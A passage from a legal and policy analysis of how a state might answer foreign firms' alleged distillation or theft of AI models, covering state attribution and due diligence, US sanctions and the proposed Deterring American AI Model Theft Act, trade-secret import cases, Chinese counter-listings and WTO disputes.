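A military's use of a firm's model also does not prove that the state directed its training. The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research* described hundreds of papers, patents and procurement documents on the army's use of AI, several of which named DeepSeek. These records show that the army uses DeepSeek's models, but not that it directed how DeepSeek trained them, just as buying a lorry does not make an army responsible for how the manufacturer got the design.

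### When a state adopts the firm's conduct

Under Article 11, a state can become responsible for private conduct after the event if it "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". The leading example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice could not establish that the militants who took the embassy were acting as agents of Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities complied. The Court held that this decision made the continuing occupation an act of Iran.

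Verbal support is a weaker link between a firm and its state. The Commission observed that governments often approve of private conduct during international controversies without accepting responsibility for it, and it required adoption to be clear and unequivocal. The Chinese commerce ministry's replies did not acknowledge that Moonshot or any other firm had done what Washington alleged, and a government cannot easily adopt conduct it says did not happen.

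Adoption can also be partial. State B might take over M2 and order its ministries to keep using it while condemning the theft of M1. State A could then attribute the continued use to State B, but would have trouble attributing the original copying. If State B instead adopted the copying without reservation, there would be good reason, in the Commission's view, to attribute it to State B from the start.

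### A state's own failure to act

State A may have a better case if it accuses State B of inaction. In the Bosnia judgment, the Court did not attribute the Srebrenica genocide to Serbia, but it held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide because it had influence over the perpetrators and did not use it. Iran was already responsible for failing to protect the embassy before it adopted the occupation. In both cases, the state's own organs committed the breach by failing to act.

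The general version of this duty comes from the 1949 Corfu Channel case, in which the Court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The standard, known as due diligence, requires reasonable efforts, so a state that makes them but fails to stop the harm has not breached it.

Governments disagree on whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects their statements and takes the view that the duty is binding. The Tallinn Manual's experts, whose project the centre sponsored, unanimously agreed with this. The positions below include those of the main opponents of this view.

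| Government or organisation | Is the duty binding in cyberspace? | Detail that matters for M2 |
|---|---|---|
| African Union (2024) | Yes | Applies if a state knew or should have known, within the limits of its capacity |
| Austria (2024) | Yes | A state that knows of a hacker group and refuses to investigate it after a complaint is in breach |
| Netherlands (2019) | Yes | The harm must be serious but need not be physical |
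| Japan (2021) | Yes | After a credible warning of serious harm, a state must use its influence over a group it supports |
| China (2021) | "No State shall knowingly allow" such use | Covers activities that undermine national security or interests |
| Canada (2022) | Still studying the question | Expects a state to take feasible steps once it knows of significant harm |
| New Zealand (2020) | Not yet convinced | Any duty should depend on actual knowledge |
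| Israel (2020) | No, a voluntary norm | Cyberspace is mostly private, so a state has less oversight than it has of a polluting power plant |
| United Kingdom (2021) | No, too little state practice | Recognises the importance of practicable steps |
| United States (2021) | Has not found the practice to support a general duty | A state that is notified of harmful activity must take reasonable steps |

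The American and Chinese statements could each be used against the government that made them. If Washington accused Beijing of failing in its duty of diligence, Beijing could reply that the United States does not recognise such a general duty. Washington could point out that China's own wording is broad enough to cover harm to American security interests. It could also rely on its own narrower view that a state must act once notified, although the American statement gives no legal basis for that requirement.

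### What the accused state knew

A state's control of its territory does not prove that it knows everything that happens there. Supporters of the duty generally accept that a state need not monitor all of its networks, but many, including Norway and Sweden, also hold a state responsible for what it should have known. Norway thinks it is easier to show that a state should have known about an operation when the operation uses well-known malware than when it uses something new and sophisticated. Distillation through thousands of ordinary-looking accounts is hard to detect even for the company that receives the requests, so State B could plausibly say that it did not notice.

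State A can remove much of that excuse by sending State B a detailed complaint with dates, account details and the name of the firm. Reuters's report of the American warning in Chengdu mentions no particular accounts or campaigns. A general warning makes it harder for China to claim ignorance of the practice, but gives it little to investigate.

The awareness alleged in the September advisory therefore matters more here than under Article 8, because a government that only knows about a campaign has not directed it but may have to try to stop it. Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted from May to July, long enough for a complaint to have some effect. But a thief could copy M1's 2 terabytes in an afternoon, and State B might learn of the theft only after the firm had finished training M2. State A would then have to argue that the duty extends to investigating the theft or stopping further use of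 the copy.

Besides knowledge, the duty requires that the firm's activity has affected a right of State A's. Many supporters of the duty also require serious harm. Denmark excludes mere inconvenience, and the Czech Republic gives interference with critical infrastructure as an example of serious non-physical harm. A developer's lost revenue fits these descriptions poorly. State A would do better to argue that M1 is dangerous, for instance because it can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals, but State A would still need to connect that danger to a right.

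Costa Rica's position could fill part of this gap. It recognises a separate duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, including non-physical harm to people or property, even if the activity causing it is lawful. Under that duty, State A might not need a rule against distillation. Few other governments recognise such a broad duty, and State B would be unlikely to accept it unless it had already endorsed it.

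### Treaties that require states to regulate firms

In 'Cyber Due Diligence', Coco and de Souza Dias describe a patchwork of protective obligations that states owe in cyberspace. They criticise the assumption that states have either accepted one general rule or owe no diligence there. For a controlled model, the most useful such obligation would be a treaty clause specifying what each government must forbid firms to do.

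Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a good template. Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the party itself to do, and must pass criminal laws against it. It must not permit such activities in any place under its control, and its criminal laws must also cover its nationals abroad. It must tell the treaty's organisation what measures it has taken and give other parties legal assistance.

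A similar clause for AI would be easier for State A to use than the effective control test, because State A would not have to prove that State B's government had ordered, paid for or approved of anything. State B would breach the clause if it had never made unlawful derivation a crime. If it had such a law but never enforced it, State A could argue that State B had permitted the activity.

The template's provision on conduct abroad is weak for AI because it covers natural persons but not companies. The White House alleged that Moonshot used Nvidia chips in Thailand. If State B's firm trained M2 in a rented data centre in a third country, State B would have to extend its criminal law to the engineers who were its nationals, but the third country would be mainly responsible for the company's conduct there. A treaty on models could cover companies wherever they train.

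UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) applies to all UN members, whether or not they have joined the relevant weapons treaties. Members must not support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they must adopt and enforce laws against such efforts. They must also control "related materials", which the resolution defines to include technology on national control lists that could help design or make these weapons.

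That definition might cover the weights of a model that could help design a biological weapon, if a state had put them on its control list. This reading is untested, and the resolution does not specify whose list counts. The US control on weights presumably no longer exists, so the United States would first have to find another control-list entry that covered the model. Even then, the duty would be to secure the weights and control their export. The resolution would not cover a firm that distilled a harmless coding assistant.

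### M2 with different developers

Suppose a laboratory in State B's science ministry fine-tuned stolen M1 weights to make M2. Article 4 attributes that work to State B even if the minister had forbidden it. State B is not automatically responsible for the original theft, since the laboratory may have bought the weights from a criminal. State A would have to show that officials took part in the theft or that the laboratory's use of the weights was itself a breach. If an employee had taken the weights home and built M2 for a private business, the work would probably not be attributable to State B, and State A would have to ask whether State B had failed to act.

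State ownership of the laboratory may not establish who did each part of the work. Tobin reported that China's government finances a network of laboratories that often work with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. If State B's laboratory designed M2 while a private partner secretly collected M1's answers, State B would be responsible for the design work but not necessarily for the collection. The claim that State B was also responsible for the collection would be stronger if laboratory staff had chosen the questions, or had known where the answers came from and asked for more.

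Suppose M2's developer is a start-up that receives 15 percent of its research budget from a city government. The funding alone does not make the start-up's conduct attributable to State B. But if the grant contract required the start-up to obtain M1's answers through false accounts, that requirement would count as an instruction from a state organ, because Article 4 includes local authorities. State B could not avoid responsibility on the ground that its national government did not know about the contract.

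If the contract has no terms covering M1, State A can send State B the account records and ask it to intervene. On Japan's view, State B might have to use the influence its funding gives it if State A could show the necessary risk of serious harm. For example, State B could suspend the grant while it investigated. If State B examined the firm's records in good faith and found no evidence of distillation, it would have a strong defence even if M2 later turned out to be a derivative. Under a treaty clause like Article VII, State A could also ask whether State B had a law against what the firm was accused of doing.

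Finally, suppose the developer is wholly private and State B defends it after the accusation. State B does not adopt the firm's conduct when its spokesman calls the claim baseless. A decree ordering the firm to keep collecting M1's answers as part of a national programme would be much stronger evidence of adoption, and anything the firm collected under that order would also be attributable to State B under Article 8. If State B instead refused to look at State A's evidence and promised to protect the firm from foreign investigators, that would probably not be adoption, but it would help State A argue that State B knew of the accusation and chose not to act.

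## Domestic sanctions and import cases

If State A proceeds against the firm under its own law, it does not have to attribute M2 to State B. It can cut a foreign firm off from State A's exports, banks and market without asking an international body to rule on the facts. State A's officials make the accusation, weigh the evidence and choose the penalty. If State B thinks the penalty breaks a treaty, State A may have to justify it, perhaps as a countermeasure, but usually only after the penalty has taken effect.

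The United States has several such procedures. They differ greatly in how much chance they give the firm to answer.

### How a firm gets onto the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides whom to put on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Its members are the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury, according to the November 2026 rule quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Any member can propose a name. Under Commerce's regulations, the committee has 30 days to vote once all members have the proposal, and a majority is enough. A department that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials and then to the President. A firm being considered takes no part and may first learn of the decision from the government's official journal.

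The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the firm has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. In its first article on distillation, Just Security called this a relatively low threshold and wrote that the published facts appeared to meet it. The activity doesn't have to be illegal, so the committee need not decide whether distillation is theft. It also doesn't have to find that M2 is a derivative. If M1's logs gave it reason to think the firm was behind the false accounts, it could list the firm without anyone comparing the two models.

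A listed firm's suppliers need a licence to send it anything covered by the US export regulations, and Commerce often presumes that it will refuse. The regulations cover American chips, software and technology anywhere in the world. They also cover some foreign-made goods, and how many depends on the listing. Tom's Hardware reported that Commerce's November listing of the chip company Megaspeed omitted the Footnote 4 designation, which extends the controls to many more foreign products made with American technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the listing therefore had essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia processors, most of which are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware disagreed, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide and the listing makes refusal of a licence much more likely.

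The Entity List restricts what a listed firm can receive, but it does not freeze the firm's money or stop Americans from downloading M2. Just Security conceded that a listing cannot by itself reach computing power that a firm uses through intermediaries or in data centres in Southeast Asia. It also cited findings by Kharon, a risk intelligence company, that listed Chinese technology companies had created unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. Commerce wrote a rule extending listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

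A listed firm can ask the committee in writing to remove it. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a firm on the list, and the regulations allow no appeal. Some firms are removed after changing their conduct. In October 2024 Commerce removed Sandvine, a Canadian network-equipment company, after it overhauled its business and began leaving non-democratic countries. Commerce had listed the company eight months earlier over web monitoring and censorship in Egypt. Just Security suggested that Washington ask distillers for verifiable commitments to end their campaigns and dismantle their networks of false accounts.

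### No listing for distillation so far

The US government does not appear to have listed any developer for distillation as of early December 2026. In April, the House of Representatives' China committee wanted the Commerce Department to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Hansen (2026) was still calling for such listings in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

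The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025 for using AI to advance China's military modernisation. If Anthropic's accusation is right, a year and a half on the list did not stop Zhipu from using an American model.

The seven firms Commerce listed in November also included Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign. But Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, reported that Commerce listed all seven over the risk that they would divert advanced chips. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", saying Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to seek "all legal avenues", according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. This denial does not answer the stated ground because,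 as Bot Mutiny pointed out, Commerce had claimed only a significant risk of diversion, not that any had occurred. A developer listed over the risk of distillation would have the same difficulty, because denying past distillation would not disprove a future risk.

### Blocking sanctions and the 2022 trade-secret law

Blocking sanctions affect a firm's money as well as its supplies. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the President can declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, then order Americans to freeze a foreign firm's property and stop dealing with it. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) usually decides whom to sanction, using criteria in the President's order. The sanctions automatically cover any company at least half owned by blocked persons.

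A firm can ask OFAC to reconsider, or it can sue in federal court. The judge decides whether OFAC acted reasonably on the record it had, and the government may show the judge classified parts of that record without showing them to the firm.

An existing order on cyber-enabled theft might already cover distillation, but Just Security preferred a new one with milder options. Under that order, Washington would first bar American cloud companies from providing listed laboratories with computing power for AI training. It could also block the property of individual executives, researchers and operators of proxy accounts. It would block the laboratories' own property only if they continued.

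Even full blocking sanctions might not keep Americans from downloading M2 if the firm has published the weights. The 1977 act exempts "information or informational materials", and two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they halted restrictions on TikTok. No court appears to have decided whether the exemption covers model weights.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 targets theft more directly. It requires the President to report regularly to Congress on foreign persons who knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must also pose a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, or economic or financial health. The President must impose at least five of twelve sanctions on any company in the report, unless he waives them in the national interest. The twelve include placement on the Entity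 List.

This law applies most clearly to stolen weights. The words "benefited from" might also cover a firm that merged a leaked copy of M1 into its own model, provided the firm knew of the theft and M1 was still secret. The law applies less clearly to distillation, because a collection of M1's answers may not be a trade secret.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress has considered a law written specifically for distillation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The person querying the model must also do one of three things:

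- circumvent an access control, identity check or geographic restriction
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- breach terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from circumstances such as their volume and timing, their concentration on particular capabilities, coordination between accounts, and any overlap with the development of another model. Training that complies with the owner's terms would not count as an attack.

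Under the third condition, an honest customer who trains a model on M1's answers, under its own name, could count as an attacker. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that terms of service are private contracts that vary between providers, change often and forbid much that is harmless. She supports the bill but would limit it to account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

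The definition refers to "querying", so it probably doesn't cover a firm that copied M1's weights or merged a leaked file, although the bill's opening statement of policy mentions weights. It also protects only closed models with American owners, so the bill would not apply if an American company extracted capabilities from a closed Chinese model.

The bill makes any foreign person who carries out or attempts an extraction attack an "entity of concern", whatever their country. It also covers foreign businesses that knowingly give these entities accounts to get around a provider's location restrictions. It exempts services that merely help people in China or Russia reach the internet for free expression.

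Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of State would have to determine who had conducted extraction attacks, who had supplied the accounts and which countries they operated from. The Secretary would also have to identify any government agencies in countries of concern that had given material assistance. A finding of government assistance would support a claim of attribution but not settle it. A report to Congress would follow within 210 days, with annual updates for three years and, if necessary, a classified annex.

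The State Department would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" naming those it found to have conducted or directed attacks in the past year. The bill sets no standard of proof for the list and provides no hearing or removal procedure.

Being on the public list would carry no penalty in itself. The President could block the identified entities' property but would not have to. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a second article by the same author, defends this discretion, arguing that a President who can postpone sanctions can offer to do so in return for a change in conduct. The End-User Review Committee would have to vote on Entity List additions within 210 days. Read literally, however, this duty applies only to entities identified in follow-up assessments, so the committee would not have to vote on laboratories named in the first assessment.

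The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, and it does not appear to have gone further. A late-April copy of the bill's page in The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* shows that neither chamber had passed it. In its cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office still treated it as a committee bill on 28 May. The office estimated that the bill would require $35 million in spending through 2031 and affect very few additional people and companies. In November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it.

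Supporters could have used the annual defence bill, which Just Security had mentioned as an option. But in early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that three measures were going into the defence package, and all three concern chips and chipmaking equipment. The final text had not yet appeared. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and bills not passed by then lapse.

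Congress has not settled on a definition of the offence either. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* describes a later bill that would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to work with companies on a definition of distillation attacks and voluntary standards for preventing them.

### What happened when listed firms sued

The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi won an early court challenge to its place on a Pentagon list. In January 2021 the Defense Department designated it a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from a Chinese ministry. In March a federal judge found this evidence inadequate and suspended the designation, and the department dropped it in May.

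Later challengers faced a broader statute, Section 1260H of the 2021 defence authorisation act, which also covers companies that contribute to China's defence industry through the country's policy of "military-civil fusion". In July 2025 a district judge upheld the designation of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles. In September he also upheld the designation of DJI, a drone maker. He rejected several of the Pentagon's claims about DJI, including that the Communist Party owned or controlled it, but found the company's recognition by a state agency and the military uses of its drones sufficient. Both companies appealed. A laboratory designated under this statute could therefore lose even if it disproved much of the Pentagon's case.

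Firms on the Entity List have even less recourse, because Congress exempted Commerce's export-control decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies. In 2020 Commerce listed Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, over alleged forced labour, which the company denied. A federal appeals court refused in 2022 to suspend the listing. The court could intervene only if Commerce had clearly exceeded its legal powers, so it did not decide whether the company had used forced labour. Moonshot would have the same problem if Commerce listed it over Kimi K3 and the company sued to show that it had never distilled Claude.

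A firm might also rely on the Constitution. In Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment (2014), the same appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company with property in the United States had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. A foreign developer with no property in the United States or other substantial connection to it generally has no such right.

### A hearing at the International Trade Commission

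Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 provides a much fuller hearing. A company can ask the US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, to exclude goods whose importation involves unfair acts, including misappropriation of trade secrets. M1's developer would file the complaint, and an administrative law judge would hear the evidence. Both sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Their outside lawyers can see the other side's secrets but may not show them to their clients. The developer would have to prove the misappropriation and substantial injury, or the threat of it, to an American industry. The Commission's decision can be appealed, and the President can disapprove an exclusion order within 60 days.

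The leading trade-secret case is TianRui v. International Trade Commission (2011). The American company Amsted had licensed a secret process for casting steel railway wheels to foundries in China. TianRui, a Chinese competitor that had failed to agree on a licence, hired nine employees from one of these foundries. After a ten-day hearing, the judge concluded that TianRui had taken the process, based partly on similarities between its specifications and that foundry's. The Commission barred the wheels from import, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one, even though TianRui had taken the process entirely in China. The court found no relevant conflict with Chinese trade-secret law or with Article 39 of TRIPS.

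M1's developer could build a similar case from M2's resemblance to M1 and evidence that the firm had access to M1. Getting the firm's training records could be harder. China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If the firm withheld the records, the adjudicator might infer that they supported the accusation.

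But most AI models don't enter the country as goods. In ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission (2015), a company in Pakistan designed a series of tooth positions on a computer and sent the files to Texas, where an affiliate used them to make dental aligners. At the request of Align, the maker of Invisalign, the Commission tried to bar the transmissions. The appeals court ruled, again by two votes to one, that the Commission has power only over "articles", which are material things. The dissenting judge thought the law should cover digital imports too.

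Under that ruling, the Commission cannot stop Americans from downloading M2 or using it over the internet from servers abroad. It could exclude robots or phones with M2 installed if the developer proved its case. The manufacturer might avoid such an order by shipping the devices without M2 and letting buyers download it.

### China's counter-listings

Beijing has similar powers and could use them to retaliate or to act on its own claim that US companies have distilled Chinese models.

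| Chinese tool | What it can do to a foreign firm | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | Restrict trade with and investment in China, bar staff from entry, impose fines | State its case during an investigation, if there is one, and apply for removal |
| Export-control list (under a 2020 law) | Cut off Chinese goods with both civilian and military uses | Apply for removal after dealing with the reason for its listing |
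| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Freeze property in China, forbid dealings with people there, refuse visas | The statute makes the ministries' decisions final |

China added the American clothing group PVH and the American gene-sequencing company Illumina to its Unreliable Entity List in February 2025, on the day new US tariffs took effect. China's commerce ministry can skip the investigation when it considers the facts clear, so it can act as quickly as the American committee.

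A ban on trade with China would cost Anthropic little, since it doesn't sell access to Claude there. Just Security expected export controls on critical minerals to do more damage, because the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths. In July, Beijing was also considering restricting foreign users' access to Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*. That would affect American companies that build on new Chinese models, but China could not recall weights they had already downloaded.

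### Haste, secret evidence and retaliation

A quick vote on a low threshold could penalise the wrong firm. According to Just Security, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests, so its traffic may not all have come from the same customer. Supporters of sanctions answer that distillers replace banned accounts within hours, and they agree with FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that attackers should lose more than they gain. Acting quickly would be easier to defend if Commerce could correct mistakes just as easily, but this is less likely because removal requires a unanimous vote.

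Commerce and the Treasury also rely on unpublished records, which often include classified intelligence. Maldonado expects the proposed public list to depend heavily on AI companies' disclosures that haven't been independently verified, and warns that it could harm wrongly identified organisations and prompt international legal challenges. Just Security replies that the bill would help by requiring public findings about each laboratory's methods. But the State Department would need a model owner's permission to publish the owner's confidential information, so Anthropic could keep its logs out of the public list even if they were the main evidence. Maldonado would require a public summary of the evidence behind each designation. Congress could also follow the Trade Commission's practice and let a firm's outside lawyers examine the logs in confidence.

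Sanctions risk retaliation even if the accusation is true and the evidence is public. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Reuters in July that retaliation against US sanctions could wreck both the planned AI dialogue and the September meeting between Trump and Xi. The two presidents did agree on a dialogue, but Washington had not listed anyone for distillation, so his warning remains untested. The proposal in Just Security would reduce the risk by tying each step to documented conduct and announcing in advance what would reverse it. In any case, American cloud providers would have to screen their customers for links to listed laboratories, and American companies with products built on Chinese open-weight models would have to find out whether blocking sanctions allowed them to continue.

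## World Trade Organization cases

Only member governments can bring cases to the World Trade Organization (WTO), so a firm that State A has sanctioned cannot complain there itself. State B can complain on the firm's behalf, for example if State A has banned M2. State A can also bring a case arguing that State B fails to protect trade secrets. The United States and China both accepted the WTO's jurisdiction when they joined, so neither can stop the other's complaint from going to a panel, which usually consists of three trade specialists. But a panel rules only on the WTO's own agreements, so it could not decide whether China had broken the 2015 understanding on cyber theft, and it has no power over Moonshot.

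Membership also limits what State A may do alone. Under Article 23 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU), the WTO's procedural treaty, a member that wants redress for a breach of WTO rules must bring a case and may not declare the breach on its own. If Washington imposed tariffs on China for violating TRIPS without a panel's finding, China could challenge them under this article. In November 2026, Brazil cited the DSU when it asked for a panel on two sets of US tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

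### From consultations to adoption

The complaining government first asks for consultations. If these fail, it can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, to set up a panel. The accused government can block the first request, but a second is in practice granted automatically, as The Express Tribune's *WTO to examine EU complaint over China high-tech patents* explained. Only a consensus against the panel, which the complainant would have to join, could stop it. The same rule applies to adoption, the step that makes a panel's report binding.

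The DSU's time limits are short, and governments and panels often miss them. The table compares these limits with the timeline of WTO dispute DS611, a European Union complaint against China. Dacheng's *EU v China* lists the early dates in that dispute.

| Step | Limit in the DSU | DS611 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days before the complainant may request a panel | EU asked for consultations on 18 February 2022 |
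| Panel established | At the second meeting that considers the request | EU requested a panel on 7 December 2022 and got it on 27 January 2023 |
| Panel report | Nine months from establishment at most | Public in April 2025, after 27 months |
| Appeal | 60 days, or 90 at most | 90 days, ending on 21 July 2025 |
| Adoption | Within 60 days of the panel report, or 30 days of an appeal report | Not needed, because the appeal went to arbitration |

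A WTO case is supposed to take about a year without an appeal and fifteen months with one, but DS611 took three years and five months. An earlier American case about Chinese intellectual property enforcement ran from April 2007 to March 2009 without an appeal, according to *Parties Accept WTO Dispute Settlement Report On China IP Protection* (Mara, 2009). M2 could well be obsolete before a panel ruled on it, and WTO remedies generally apply only to the future.

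### State A complains about trade-secret protection

State A would rely on both the duty to protect secrets in Article 39 of TRIPS and the agreement's rules on enforcement. Article 41 requires legal procedures that permit effective action against infringement. Under Article 43, courts must be able to order a party to hand over evidence it controls, once the other side has presented the evidence reasonably available to it. This would help M1's developer, because the firm's training records are in State B. State B would reply that Article 41 doesn't oblige it to create special courts or to favor intellectual property over other areas of law when it allocates enforcement resources.

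Published laws are the easiest measures to challenge at the WTO. In March 2018 the United States challenged Chinese technology-licensing regulations in DS542. It said the regulations let Chinese joint-venture partners keep using foreign technology after a licence ended, and imposed worse terms on foreign licensors than on Chinese ones. The claims concerned patents and equal treatment, not Article 39. In an investigation published the same week, the US government also accused China of breaking into American companies' networks, but it left that accusation out of the WTO case.

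China rewrote the regulations in March 2019. In June, the United States asked the panel to suspend its work until the end of the year, and China agreed, according to the panel's notice (WTO, *China*, 2019). A panel's authority lapses after twelve months of suspension. *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* counts one case against China that lapsed, almost certainly DS542. The United States got a change in the law but no ruling that it could cite against China later. Such outcomes are common. Of the 27 completed matters against China in that count, 15 ended in an agreed solution and 12 ended with China carrying out a ruling.

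It's harder to win a complaint about how a government applies its law. In the 2007 case, the United States argued that China set its thresholds for prosecuting counterfeiters and pirates so high that commercial infringers escaped. The panel found that the United States had not supplied enough evidence of what counted as commercial scale in the Chinese market. It upheld some of the other US claims, and Mara noted that both governments said the outcome affirmed their positions. A complaint over distillation would need similar evidence from Chinese courts.

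DS611 shows that a government can use court judgments to prove that another country has an unwritten policy. The dispute concerned standard-essential patents, which cover technology that a device must use to work with, for example, a mobile network. Chinese courts had ordered patent holders not to sue in other countries, under threat of heavy fines, though no published Chinese rule required such orders. The EU cited five of the orders, all from 2020, and official endorsements of them. The panel accepted that an unwritten policy existed but rejected the EU's main patent claims, and the EU appealed.

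The appeal arbitrators reversed the panel on that point. They held that a member must not "frustrate the patent owner's ability to exercise the exclusive rights" granted by another member (quoted in China IPR's *The WTO's Arbitral Decision on Chinese SEP Practices in DS 611*, 2025). The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, objects in *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) that the ruling departs from the established reading of TRIPS and reduces states' freedom to run their own legal systems.

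State A could use the DS611 ruling if a court in State B ordered M1's developer to drop a lawsuit in State A. A panel might still refuse to extend the ruling from patents to trade secrets, because a government grants a patent, while a trade secret exists only as long as its owner keeps it secret. If State B's courts merely reject a claim that the developer brings there, State A could use the method in DS611 to prove that a policy exists, but the ruling would give it little help in showing that the policy is unlawful.

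The case also shows how difficult it is to confirm that an unwritten policy has ended. The Brussels Times' *WTO ruling favoring EU forces China to end patent lawsuit injunction policy* reported the European Commission's account of its success. The headline of ip fray's *China withdrew antisuit policy to the extent that it ever existed* left open whether there had been a policy, and added that the EU was still monitoring China.

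The EU's second patent complaint, DS632, concerns Chinese courts that set worldwide licence terms, as a Chongqing court did in 2023 for Nokia's patents over Nokia's objections. China refused the first panel request in February 2026, and the Dispute Settlement Body set up the panel on 19 March. The panel does not appear to have reported yet. Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel* asks how the EU can object when its own highest court lets European judges rule on the infringement of foreign patents. The United States would face a similar question over distillation. Its own trade-secret law on distillation is unsettled, so it could hardly fault a Chinese court for rejecting a developer's claim.

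The closest precedent for State A's complaint is Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property (2020), in which Qatar complained that a pirate service called beoutQ was retransmitting the programmes of beIN, a Qatari sports broadcaster. The panel found that Saudi Arabia had broken TRIPS by not prosecuting beoutQ, despite evidence that people within its jurisdiction ran it, and by preventing beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers. Qatar did not have to attribute the piracy to the Saudi state.

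The part about lawyers would also apply to M1, because TRIPS requires fair civil procedures for trade secrets too. The part about prosecution would not apply, because TRIPS requires criminal penalties only for wilful trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy on a commercial scale. State B may therefore choose to treat the taking of a trade secret as a purely civil matter.

### State B challenges a ban on M2

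Suppose instead that State A bans M2 and State B complains. The result may depend on whether M2 is a good or a service. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and its Article XI forbids import bans unless an exception applies. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) guarantees market access only in sectors that a member has listed in its schedule of commitments. If M2 is neither, State B may have no claim, since TRIPS protects intellectual property but does not give anyone a right to sell it abroad.

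| How users get M2 | Probable classification | Effect on State B's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Installed in an imported phone or robot | Good | Import ban breaches GATT unless State A can justify it |
| Weights on an imported drive | Good, or at least the drive is | Same, though State A could admit the drive and ban use of the file |
| Weights downloaded from abroad | Unsettled | State B would plead both agreements |
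| Paid access to servers abroad | Service | State A must have listed a sector that covers it |

State B has two precedents for the last row. In US – Gambling (2005), brought by Antigua and Barbuda, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a total ban on online betting amounted to a quota of zero in a sector the United States had opened. In a 2009 case about publications and audiovisual products, the Appellate Body read China's commitment on distributing sound recordings to include distribution over the internet, although China said it had meant physical discs. The United States has listed computer services, including data processing, among its commitments, and State B could argue that those words now cover a model that customers use over the internet.

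From 1998, WTO members repeatedly agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, which include software, but avoided deciding how to classify them. That moratorium lapsed on 30 March 2026, after ministers failed to reach consensus in Yaoundé, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). By May, 60 of the 166 members had agreed to a permanent ban on such duties among themselves. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that a later two-day meeting of the council did not revive the moratorium.

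The moratorium never covered import bans, so its lapse does not make a ban on M2 any more lawful. The lapse may, however, let State A tax downloads of M2. According to Mail & Guardian, some members also hold that WTO rules apply whatever technology carries the trade. On that view, State B could challenge a ban on downloads, but it would still have to choose between the goods rules and the services rules. If the firm gives M2's weights away, there may also be little lost trade, which the WTO uses to set the permitted level of retaliation.

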